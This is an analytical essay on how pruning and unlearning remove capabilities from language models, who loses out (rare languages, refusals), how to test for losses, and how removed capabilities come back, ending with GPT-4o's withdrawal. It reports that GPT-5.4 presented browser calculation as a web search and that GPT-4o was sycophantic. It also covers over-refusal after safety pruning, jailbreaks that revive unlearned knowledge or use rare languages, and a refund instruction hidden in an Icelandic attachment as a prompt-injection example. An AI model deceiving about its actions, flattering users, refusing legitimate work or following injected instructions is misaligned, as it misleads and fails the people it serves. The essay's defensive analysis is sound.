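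In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for testing on several periods. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation.

Logs from other periods still contain only what customers have already asked, so they leave out emergencies such as a first data breach.

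#### Tasks written by experts

People who know a subject can write tasks that are missing from the logs. The company could pay an Icelandic bookkeeper to write questions about invoices, and a security engineer to write messages customers might send after a breach. These experts can also describe what a good answer should contain, which a log does not record. But they will miss needs they cannot imagine, and their requests may be clearer and more complete than those of real customers.

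A set of hand-picked tasks also gives little idea of how often failures will happen. Williams and colleagues tried to predict whether forbidden content would become more or less common after a new model's release. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions based on prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before got the direction right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for predictions based on ordinary conversations.

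#### Replaying requests through both models

Williams and colleagues made the better predictions by replaying old conversations. They cut off each conversation after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answers for misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. It was for how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real service.

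They measured misbehaviour rather than lost capabilities, but the support company could use the same method. It would replay each request through the original and reduced models and have a grader compare the answers. The grader must know Icelandic well, so it cannot be the reduced model.

OpenAI says its replays cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. With 200 Icelandic requests a month, the 120 extra failures are about one in 83,000 of all requests, which is frequent enough to measure. With only ten Icelandic requests, the same fall would cause six extra failures, or about one in 1.7 million, which is too rare. Replaying every Icelandic request instead of a random sample of all requests would avoid this problem.

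A replay also omits whatever the company cannot collect or process. Williams and colleagues left out business customers and conversations with attached files. If the support company did the same, it would never test the English message with an Icelandic invoice attached. A replay generates only one new answer, so it does not show whether a customer could have gotten help by rephrasing the question.

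Agent runs are harder to replay because the model under test should not take real actions, such as issuing refunds. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses for coding agents. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code and records of past tool calls, a detector could hardly tell the simulated runs from real ones.

A company with no logs of its own could replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat. Predictions based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

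#### A staged release

In a staged release, the company gives the reduced model to a few customers first. Unlike a replay, this shows how people react to the model's answers and what they ask next. However, a trial with 1% of customers would produce only about two Icelandic requests a month, so collecting 200 would take more than eight years.

The company could include more Icelandic customers on purpose, but they are the most likely to get worse service. It would be safer to run the reduced model in the background on every Icelandic request while the customer receives the original model's answer.

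A staged release can also miss problems that customers do not recognise. OpenAI reported that before it released a version of GPT-4o that was too eager to please, its tests had generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Customer ratings could be just as misleading for an assistant that gives wrong advice in fluent Icelandic.

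#### Reports from customers

Customers will find failures that nobody thought to test for, so they need an easy way to report a bad answer together with the request that produced it. The company then has to notice a pattern in the reports.

Anthropic had trouble detecting a drop in quality in August 2025, when three bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic adds that its tests had missed the problem and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not reported.

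Anthropic had similar difficulties in 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users described very different symptoms. Three unrelated changes had each affected a different part of the traffic at different times.

These problems did not come from removing a capability, but the loss of a rare use could be even harder to notice because so few people would complain. Suppose users report one in ten failed Icelandic requests. If the success rate falls from 90% to 30%, reports rise from two a month to 14. This increase would go unnoticed among complaints about millions of English requests, but the company could detect it by sorting reports by language and comparing each language with its own past.

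Customers who do not realise an answer is wrong will not report it, and others will leave without complaining. The reporting form also has to work without the assistant, because the reduced model may not understand a complaint in Icelandic.

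## Which abilities are lost first

The support company cannot test every ability equally well, so it helps to know which ones usually degrade first. The early evidence comes from image classifiers.

### Unusual images and small groups

Hooker, Courville and colleagues pruned networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the standard ImageNet collection in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to tell real changes from chance. Deleting half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%. But in 170 categories, the change in accuracy differed significantly from the average change, and chance alone would produce only about 50 such results. Some of these categories gained accuracy, though the typical loss was far larger than the typical gain. Deleting 90% of the weights raised the number of affected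 categories to 637.

The researchers then looked for individual images that the pruned networks usually labelled differently from the full ones. These images were already difficult for the full networks, which got about 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all images. In a study with 85 people, 44% of the affected images required telling similar things apart, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. A fifth of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, so some of the apparent damage was disagreement about images with no clear right answer.

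Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer an explanation of why small groups lose more. If pruning moves a network's weights by a total distance *d*, the error on group *a* rises by at most about

‖*g*_a‖ *d* + ½ *λ*_a *d*²

where *g*_a is the gradient of the group's error and *λ*_a measures how sharply that gradient can change as the weights move.

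Small groups tend to have larger gradients because training stops when the gradients of all the examples balance. Suppose 99% of the training examples are in English and 1% are in Icelandic. At the end of training, 0.99*g*_English + 0.01*g*_Icelandic = 0, so unless both gradients are zero, the Icelandic one is 99 times as large. A small change in the weights can therefore raise the error on Icelandic much faster than the error on English. The other term, *λ*_a, tends to be larger for groups on which the model is uncertain. For a yes-or-no classifier that gives one answer a probability *f*, the limit on *λ*_a depends partly on *f*(1 − *f*), which is 0.25 when *f* is 50% but only about 0.01 when *f* is 99%.

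Tran and colleagues tested this on a network that classified faces by ethnicity. As they pruned more heavily, accuracy for the largest group, 42% of the data, held steady or rose. Accuracy for the smallest group, 7% of the data, fell drastically. The formula gives only an upper limit on the harm, so a small group will sometimes escape it.

The theory concerns groups that are rare in the training data, which may differ from those that are rare in the company's log. Icelandic is rare in both. Customers hardly ever ask how to lock an intruder out of an account, but the web has plenty of advice about it, so that ability might survive pruning better than Icelandic. A calibration set taken from the log would still put it at risk.

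### Less common languages

Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of a recent large collection of web pages, and English 42.6%. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) used the pruning method REAP, calibrated on English, to delete a quarter of the experts from four models in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. They gave the models the same 900 reading-comprehension questions in both languages. The median loss in accuracy was 1.7 percentage points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. In the worst case, Qwen3-30B lost one point in English but fell from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

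Calibrating on Lithuanian instead prevented most of the damage. Across the two pruning levels tested, it raised Lithuanian comprehension by an average of 25.5 points and never made English comprehension significantly worse. A half-and-half mixture did almost as well. This could help a company that knows which languages it has to keep.

The damage to Lithuanian seems to come from losing a few experts, since English and Lithuanian calibration kept 90–94% of the same experts when a quarter were deleted. In the last layers, the eight most-used experts accounted for 55–72% of the routing choices for Lithuanian text, compared with 19–39% for English. English calibration removed some of those eight. Rasymas and Kvedaras did not restore the deleted experts to see whether Lithuanian recovered, so this explanation rests on correlations.

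After calibration on English, the models made errors that a Lithuanian reader would notice. They often failed to stop writing, and in the translations they did finish, about a third of the words appeared in neither the reference translations nor the full models' output. One model wrote "aiščiai" for "aiškiai", which means "clearly." Customers are more likely to report errors like these than wrong advice in fluent Icelandic.

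#### Why studies of languages disagree

*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) tested compressed mixture-of-experts models on multilingual tasks from real products and found that compression did similar damage in every language on most tasks. Losses were significantly larger outside English in 9 of 40 comparisons, 8 of them on one task, writing descriptions of domains. The average gap on that task was 22.7 points, partly because a model can fail it by leaving an opening phrase untranslated, which can't happen in English.

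The choice of languages and calibration text probably explains more of this disagreement than the degree of pruning, which can't explain it alone because Lithuanian performance fell sharply when only a quarter of the experts were removed. Salim and colleagues also found English calibration adequate for moderate pruning, but they tested only widely used languages. In *Prune, Don't Merge*, up to about a third of the calibration text was not in English. Across the 48 pruned models that Rasymas and Kvedaras compared, the calibration language accounted for 39% of the variation in the gap between English and Lithuanian comprehension losses, far more than the model, the degree of pruning or the subject of the calibration text.

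The total loss depends more on how much is pruned. Deleting half the experts instead of a quarter made average losses 2.4 to 6.9 times as large. With half deleted, even with Lithuanian calibration, three of the four models lost 6–15 points of Lithuanian comprehension, and the fourth did no better than guessing.

*Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found a related effect when removing whole blocks of layers from three small models. Calibrating on English made the late blocks look less important than calibrating on Hindi, Marathi or Tamil did. A balanced mixture of English, Hindi and Marathi led to better choices of which blocks to remove in Gemma, and in Qwen at the heaviest pruning. The mixture also helped with Tamil, which was not in it and is unrelated to Hindi, so calibrating on varied languages may protect some that the developer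 forgot. The paper recommends testing this separately for each model.

#### Answers just out of reach

A pruned model that gives wrong answers in a language may still have much of its ability in that language. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then asked it questions about passages in several languages. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili.

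Many of the right answers had only moved down the pruned model's ranking. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the full model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century," although the pruned model still ranked the first token of the correct answer third. When Wen and colleagues listed the possible answers, the pruned model often chose correctly. Of the Swahili questions that the full model had answered correctly both with and without a list, the pruned model answered 39% correctly only with the list, compared with 12% in English. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide much of the loss that customers experience.

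Adding one solved example to the prompt narrowed the Swahili gap between the full and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5. The support company could easily try this by adding an Icelandic example to each Icelandic request. It may work less well on small models, since the smaller Qwen models more often failed even when given the answers. This recovery is a problem for a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability, because a single example can restore much of what pruning removed.

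### Facts and long reasoning

The questions in that experiment came with a passage containing the answer, so they are a weak test of how well a model remembers facts. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) tested both remembered knowledge and reasoning. After they used Wanda to delete half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the model kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. They conclude that compression largely spares factual knowledge.

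Raw scores exaggerate the difference between the knowledge and reasoning losses, because the knowledge tests are multiple-choice and guessing earns points. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the model kept only 43% of its original score. On GSM8K, which requires a numerical answer, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 19.5%, so the model kept 25%. Reasoning suffered more, but "largely spares" overstates how much knowledge this model kept. The phrase fits Qwen2.5-7B better, which kept about 90% on MMLU by the same calculation and 87% on GSM8K.

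None of these tests separates facts repeated on thousands of web pages from facts mentioned on only a few. Tran and colleagues' argument suggests that the rare facts would be lost first, but that is a prediction from work on image classifiers. The company should test the model on obscure facts from its own business, such as the error codes of a discontinued product.

Pruning did even more damage to long chains of reasoning. In *Think Before You Prune*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used SparseGPT to delete half the weights in each of two models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write out their reasoning before answering. They calibrated the pruning either on web text or on reasoning the model itself had written. The table gives accuracy in percent.

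| Test | Qwen-7B, full | Web text | Own reasoning | Llama-8B, full | Web text | Own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.0 | 89.4 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 76.4 | 84.8 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 92.3 | 78.3 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 56.0 | 77.1 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 43.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 45.4 | 5.8 | 26.3 |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 40.8 | 26.6 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 14.1 | 18.2 |

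After calibration on web text, the Qwen model had lost half its ability in competition mathematics, but a developer who tested it only on school mathematics would have approved it.

The length of the reasoning may be part of the cause. Suppose pruning lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.8% to 99%, and one wrong step ruins the answer. The success rate on a five-step problem then falls from 99% to 95%, but on a 100-step problem it falls from 82% to 37%. Models can catch some of their own mistakes, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

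Changing the calibration text recovered about four-fifths of the loss on AIME in the Qwen model and about half in the Llama model. The best text came from problems that were difficult for the model and had answers of medium length. Without the written-out reasoning, the model's own answers were no better for calibration than published solutions. If its log keeps only the final answers that customers saw, the support company may need to run the full model again on difficult requests and save the reasoning.

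The pruned models also wrote longer answers to hard problems, which used up some of the savings. Storing weights in fewer bits did less damage than pruning in von Rad and colleagues' tests. With AWQ, a method that uses 4 bits per weight, Llama-3.1-8B kept almost all of its knowledge score and 87% of its reasoning score.

### Legitimate knowledge near an unlearned subject

When a developer removes a dangerous subject from a model, the model may also lose ordinary knowledge close to that subject. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that this is hard to avoid because the same knowledge often has good and bad uses. For example, a vaccine researcher and an attacker may both need to know how a virus enters a cell.

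Removing only the most dangerous facts may not be enough. Barez and colleagues point out that a model that has lost one recipe for a chemical may reconstruct it from the harmless chemistry it kept. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove more of the harmless chemistry, which would make the model less useful to students and chemists.

Shilov and colleagues' work suggests that removing one subject from a model can greatly weaken its knowledge of related ones. When they removed biology, the model lost far more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than general knowledge. However, they had built the model for removal from the start, rather than applying unlearning to a finished one.

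Developers often check for side effects with tests of general knowledge, instruction following and text prediction. A loss in a few subjects close to the removed one would hardly change the average scores, so a developer has to test those subjects separately. If the support company removes the ability to write malware, it should check whether the assistant can still explain a virus warning to a customer.

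### Refusals

Pruning can also remove a model's ability to refuse harmful requests, which a customer support assistant seldom needs. If a company uses a log of past requests to decide what to prune, and the log contains no requests for malware, the weights that produce refusals will look unused. The pruned assistant could answer billing questions as well as before but no longer refuse to help an attacker write malware.

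Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, cite earlier work in which deleting as little as 3% of a model's weights compromised its safety. They studied a method that chooses which channels to skip as requests arrive, which saves computation but not memory. They pruned three models at a ratio of 30% and gave them prompts written to get around safety training. Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B each refused 38% of the prompts, and Qwen2.5-14B refused 27%.

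To protect refusals, the researchers recorded in advance how active each channel was on harmful and harmless prompts. Their system runs a small part of each new request through the model and compares the activity with both records. If the activity is closer to the harmful record, the system keeps the channels that are most active on harmful prompts, which should include those that produce refusals. Refusal rates rose to 57% for Llama, 43% for Gemma and 37% for Qwen. Patel and colleagues do not give the full models' refusal rates on these prompts, so it is unclear how much of the loss this method prevented. The protection also fails if the system classifies a harmful request as harmless.

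Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, deleted about 3% of the weights in Mistral-7B, which reduced unsafe answers to harmful prompts from 22.8% to 1.17%. To choose the weights, they had the model answer harmful prompts and used a classifier to sort its answers into safe and unsafe. They then calculated a version of Wanda's score for each weight on both groups, counting only the answer tokens, and divided the unsafe score by the safe one, much as in selective pruning. They deleted weights with high ratios in several rounds, starting with the parts of the network most involved in unsafe answers.

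Both results can hold because the two kinds of pruning delete different weights. The table gives invented scores for three weights.

| Weight | Ordinary requests | Refusals of harmful requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

Pruning with an ordinary log first deletes B, which the model needs in order to refuse requests. Si and colleagues' ratio is 1 for A, about 0.13 for B and 8 for C, so their method deletes C and keeps B. We can't tell much about safety from the share of weights deleted unless we also know how the developer chose them.

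The safer model was less useful. It refused 46% of a set of harmless requests, up from 22.7%, and its score for general conversation fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Refusals of harmless requests rose less in two larger Mistral models, from about 17% to 25%. Customers with innocent questions about passwords or break-ins could be refused.

Si and colleagues also found that the pruned model still recognised unsafe requests and was more likely to refuse them. In Casper's terms, the pruning may have changed a tendency more than it removed a skill, so an attacker might still be able to get the harmful answers.

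Pruning with ordinary data can instead make a model refuse too much. Some of Amazon's heavily pruned smart-home models began refusing legitimate commands. The support company therefore has to test its reduced model on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them. It could also add harmful requests, with proper refusals, to its calibration set. As with Icelandic, these would need to make up a much larger share of the set than of the log.

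## Restoring a removed capability

Suppose the support company has pruned its assistant using a log of English requests, and a test or a complaint then shows that Icelandic customers are getting bad answers. The company can fix this in four ways. It can send their requests to a full model it has kept, lift a restriction, reload the deleted weights, or train the reduced model to handle Icelandic again.

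The table compares these routes for a model with 100 billion weights, which takes up 200 gigabytes, and a pruned version that takes up 150. The delays are rough estimates that exclude the time it takes to notice the loss.

| Route | Delay | Extra storage | What comes back | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send requests to the full model | Seconds, if it is running | 200 GB of processor memory | The original ability, exactly | Whoever controls where requests go |
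| Reopen a restriction or module | None | None, since the weights are still in memory | The ability as it was before the restriction | Whoever controls the setting or holds all the weights |
| Reload deleted weights | Seconds to minutes | 50 GB of disk | The original ability, if nothing else has changed | Whoever holds the saved weights |
| Retrain the reduced model | Hours to weeks | The training text | An approximation | Anyone with the reduced model, suitable text and processors |

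### Keeping a full model or a switch

Keeping the full model gives customers exactly what they had before, but it can use up the savings from pruning. If the company runs one copy of its assistant, the full and pruned models together need 350 gigabytes, so it would have done better not to prune. If it runs ten copies, ten pruned models and one full model need 1,700 gigabytes, compared with 2,000 for ten full models. Roland and colleagues similarly point out that serving a separate model for each set of capabilities is inefficient when some of the models get little use. The company could instead pay an outside provider for each request to the full model, as long as the provider still offers it.

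The company also has to recognise which requests to send to the full model. A language detector would miss English messages with Icelandic attachments, but a button that lets dissatisfied customers try the full model would catch some of these.

Lifting a restriction is simpler than restoring a removed capability. With the privilege levels that Rauba and colleagues propose, the company only has to raise the level. However, the fine-tuning that makes the lower levels usable also changes the full model, so it may differ slightly from the original.

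A quick way to restore a capability does not help until somebody notices that removing it was a mistake. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an update on January 10, 2026, unintentionally reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time in its "Extended" setting. OpenAI restored it on February 4, more than three weeks later. Users had chosen that setting for themselves, so the loss of a rarely used capability such as Icelandic could easily go unnoticed for longer.

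### Why old weights may no longer fit

A disk that delivers two gigabytes a second takes 25 seconds to read 50 gigabytes of saved weights. The processors also need enough memory to hold the weights, which they may lack if the company moved to smaller machines after pruning.

If the company has changed nothing else, reloading the deleted weights restores the original model. This works after pruning with Wanda, which leaves the remaining weights unchanged. SparseGPT and recovery training adjust the remaining weights to work without the deleted ones, so reloading the deleted weights alone does not restore the original model.

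Suppose a neuron multiplies one input by 0.6 and another by 0.4, then adds the results. In English text both inputs are 1, so the output is 1.0. In Icelandic text they are 0.5 and 1.5, so the output is 0.9. The company deletes the second weight, and recovery training on English raises the first from 0.6 to 1.0. The output for English is again 1.0, but for Icelandic it is only 0.5.

If the company now puts back the old weight of 0.4, the output for Icelandic rises to 1.1, closer to the original 0.9. But the output for English also rises, to 1.4, which makes the model worse in the language that almost all its customers use.

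In a real model, the neurons that feed a restored neuron will have changed, so its old weights multiply signals they were never trained on. In a mixture-of-experts model, further training may have altered the router so that it no longer sends a restored expert the tokens that expert used to process.

Saving the whole original model and restoring all of it is safer, but takes 200 gigabytes of disk instead of 50. Restoring it also discards all the training the company has since done on the reduced model. To have both the removed capability and the later training, the company has to repeat that training on the full model, which produces a new, untested model.

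### What retraining costs

A company that kept no copy of the original model has to train the ability back in. Most measurements of what this takes come from security research, where the person retraining the model is an attacker.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, made the model Yi-6B unlearn a collection of scientific abstracts and computer code. One method raised the model's error on this material while keeping its other predictions close to the original. Accuracy on the material fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. One round of fine-tuning on the same material brought accuracy back to about 77%. Training on other data restored it more slowly.

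Xu and colleagues could make the loss permanent by repeating the unlearning many times with aggressive settings, but the model then usually lost its other abilities permanently too. They found one case of forgetting that seemed both permanent and limited to the intended material.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared how well different kinds of removal resist retraining. They trained models on web text after filtering out medical documents. For some models, they also used one training step in every 50 to raise the error on part of the removed text. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text did.

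In models with about a billion weights, restoring the removed capability took 0.10 million tokens after filtering and 0.15 million after filtering plus RMU unlearning. It took 2.09 million after deliberate suppression during training, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. At the smallest model size, 113 million weights, restoring it after suppression took only about three times as many tokens as after filtering.

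Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion that the billion-weight models had trained on. 0.10 million tokens is roughly 75,000 words, the length of a novel, which is far too little to teach a model medicine. The filtered model probably learned mainly how biomedical papers are written, which is enough to predict their text much better. On medical questions, the suppressed model was still worse than the filtered one after about 16 million tokens of fine-tuning.

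This helps explain why O'Brien and colleagues found filtering so much harder to undo. They tested knowledge of dangerous biology with questions, and their filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights, were substantially resistant to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. They cite many studies in which safeguards added after pretraining failed within several hundred steps. The two studies also differ in subject and model size, so their token counts are not directly comparable.

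The support company may need only a modest amount of Icelandic text to retrain its assistant, since Wen and colleagues closed most of a pruned model's gap in Swahili with a single solved example in the prompt. It may need much more if pruning destroyed the ability, and Icelandic text is scarce. The company should test the retrained assistant on customers' questions, because the model might learn to write plausible Icelandic long before it can explain an invoice in it.

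### Capabilities that return by accident

A company that fine-tunes its reduced model for some ordinary purpose can unintentionally restore part of a capability it had removed.

*A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* describes a 2025 case in which researchers made a model forget a set of news articles, and it became worse at answering questions. To repair this, they fine-tuned it on a general collection of instructions and answers. The model improved, but it also recovered its knowledge of the articles. The collection was unlikely to contain anything from the articles, so the researchers concluded that the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

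Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, looked for the kind of harmless training most likely to restore a removed capability. They used a model that had learned about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of them. They then tested whether it could still name one of the ten when asked, for example, for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a given date.

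They then fine-tuned the model on one of two harmless sets of questions. The first asked for other facts about the forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces. The second asked for full names in the same form of words, but only for authors the model still remembered. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, training on the first set never brought the forgotten names back, while a few updates on the second set did, so the form of the sentences mattered more than their subject.

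Earlier research had concluded that training a model on text about the removed subject restored more of the capability than training on other text. Yoon and colleagues repeated those tests with the same number of training steps for every text, and most of the difference disappeared. On a test about Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much as descriptions of Harry Potter did.

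The proposed remedy is to rephrase the unwanted questions in many ways before the unlearning. This made accidental recovery much less likely and did less damage to the model's other abilities. The main experiments tested facts in a rigid question format, so they are weaker evidence about skills such as writing malware. But support tickets also tend to follow fixed forms, so a company that regularly trains on them has reason to be careful.

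Fine-tuning does not always fully restore a removed capability. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge still scored well below the original model on questions about it after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text.

A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the old knowledge survived, since the new training may have taught the model something useful. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) controls for this by applying the same fine-tuning to a second model that never learned the facts. Any extra recovery in the unlearned model then comes from what the unlearning left behind. The experiments used small models that store facts as links between people, places and things. A company can rarely afford to train a second language model for comparison, but it can repeat its removal tests after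 every round of fine-tuning.

Whether a removal needs to withstand later training depends on the capability. If training on new Danish tickets happened to restore the assistant's Icelandic, customers would be better off.

### Who holds the switch

A developer that removes a dangerous capability wants restoring it to be easy for itself and hard for everyone else. Unlearning serves this goal poorly, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model about as easily as the developer can.

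Keeping the removed capability in a separate module works better. If a developer trains a model with GRAM, publishes the core and keeps the virology module, the developer can switch virology back on in its own copy. An outsider has to train the published model on virology papers, which was about as hard as with a filtered model in Roland and colleagues' tests. Those tests used only 512 passages of text, and the researchers expect a better-equipped attacker to recover more of the capability.

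A developer that keeps a backup has to protect it. A thief who takes it gets the capability without having to do any training, so a company with a full backup has removed the capability only from its product. Destroying every copy would prevent such a theft but would make a mistaken removal very expensive to correct. That could be worthwhile for instructions on making a pathogen more dangerous, but it would make no sense for a harmless capability such as knowledge of Icelandic.

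Fine-tuning services let customers retrain a model without having its weights, which stay on the provider's servers. Barez and colleagues note that tests of unlearning may need to consider these services. If the support company's provider offers one, a customer might revive a removed capability, deliberately or by accident. The provider should therefore test customers' fine-tuned versions as well as its own.

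Restoring a capability by publishing the missing weights cannot be undone. O'Brien and colleagues quote an international safety report's warning that nobody can roll back all copies of a published model. They also found that their filtered models could use dangerous knowledge supplied in the prompt. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying such knowledge in the prompt.

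### Conditions for a safe restoration

Before restoring a capability, a company needs evidence that somebody has a legitimate use for it. It should then limit access to the people who need it, log how they use it and set an end date for their access. It also has to run new safety tests and make sure it can quickly withdraw the capability again.

The tests have to cover the restored system, even if the original model once passed them. Since the capability was removed, the company may have given the assistant new tools, or written filters only for the languages the pruned model could handle. An attacker could then hide an instruction to issue a refund in an Icelandic attachment, which the pruned model would have misunderstood but the restored one would follow. An old copy of the model would also lack any safety training done after it was saved.

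According to OpenAI's release notes, the company rolled back a new version of its o4-mini model in June 2025 after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. A company can roll back a model this quickly only if it still has the previous version and is watching for problems.

#### Icelandic

One credible complaint should be enough for the company to restore support for Icelandic, because restoring it does little harm if nobody turns out to need it. Every customer should have access without applying, since a customer who has to prove she needs Icelandic will probably give up.

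The best option is to send Icelandic requests to the full model. Paying per request would cost very little, since there are only about ten a month. The company should first test how the full model handles harmful requests in Icelandic, because attackers have used less common languages to get around safeguards. It can then log how many requests are sent this way and how often they succeed, without having staff read them.

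When an automatic expiry date arrives, someone should check that the route still works and is still safe. Renewing access only if use is high enough would be a mistake, because it would repeat the reasoning that led the company to remove Icelandic. If attackers start using the route, the company can switch it off and send the requests to a human agent.

#### A hazardous capability

Restoring a capability such as advanced virology requires more evidence than a complaint, because an attacker could send the same one. If a vaccine researcher asks an AI provider to restore it, the provider should check who she is, where she works and what her project requires.

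It should restore the capability only for her account, on its own servers, and never send her the weights. A module, a separate full model or Rauba and colleagues' allocator would work, but reloading or retraining the shared model would restore virology for every user.

The tests should check what the model can do with dangerous combinations, such as virology and laboratory tools. Reviewers need to see the content of suspicious requests, so the researcher must accept less privacy than an Icelandic customer. Her access should end with the project unless she applies again, and the provider should be able to cut it off at once.

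The delays and mistaken refusals may justify a faster procedure for institutions the provider already knows. But one wrong approval could do far more harm than a delay or mistaken refusal, and the provider can't take back an answer once someone has it. The provider may reasonably refuse to restore the most dangerous knowledge for anyone.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

The best-known public case of restoration involved a whole model. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and withdrew GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT as each user got the new one. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) notes that ordinary users had no transition period. A spokesperson told VentureBeat (*ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*) that the change would save users from picking a model for each task. Enterprise and education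 customers could keep the old models for 60 days.

Many users protested, and on August 8 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12 it was available by default to all paying users (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*). Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it again.

The return took only days because OpenAI had never deleted the model. GPT-4o had stayed available in the API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI only had to restore access in one product.

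On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. The model again stayed in the API. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could use it in their custom assistants until April 3. OpenAI has since given longer notice for some models, such as 90 days for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5.

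#### What the 0.1% leaves out

ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so even 0.1% of them is 700,000 people. The actual number may have been lower, because OpenAI's 0.1% figure is for daily use.

The share also depends on who could choose the model. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying users. If the 0.1% it reported is a share of all ChatGPT users, and 5% of them paid, then about 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say which users it counted.

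The way OpenAI offered GPT-4o will also have lowered its use. Before August 2025, it was the default for most users, and many never switched models. Afterwards, they had to pick it from a menu. A developer that makes a capability harder to reach and then measures its use will tend to underestimate how many people need it.

A usage share also doesn't measure how much each user would lose. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6.3% described both this dependence and an emotional attachment. Some paying customers objected mainly to losing their choice of model. Some users tried to build their own versions before the final retirement, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,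 2026).

The way OpenAI handled the withdrawal caused much of the anger. In a larger collection of posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) counted 8,548 about people's experiences with GPT-4o and 8,787 about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it. Other posts discussed how much notice users got and whether the replacements were ready. These studies cover people who cared enough to post, so they don't show how most GPT-4o users felt.

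After the protests, OpenAI reported that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But that warmth was close to a known fault. OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes its style as people-pleasing. Strong demand for a capability shows that people will miss it, but the developer still has to test whether restoring it is safe.

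GPT-4o's users knew what OpenAI had taken away because the model had a name, and there were enough of them to campaign publicly for its return. Most people who rely on a rarely used capability lack these advantages. The support company's few Icelandic customers, for example, would notice only that the assistant had become worse, and they have no way of finding one another.
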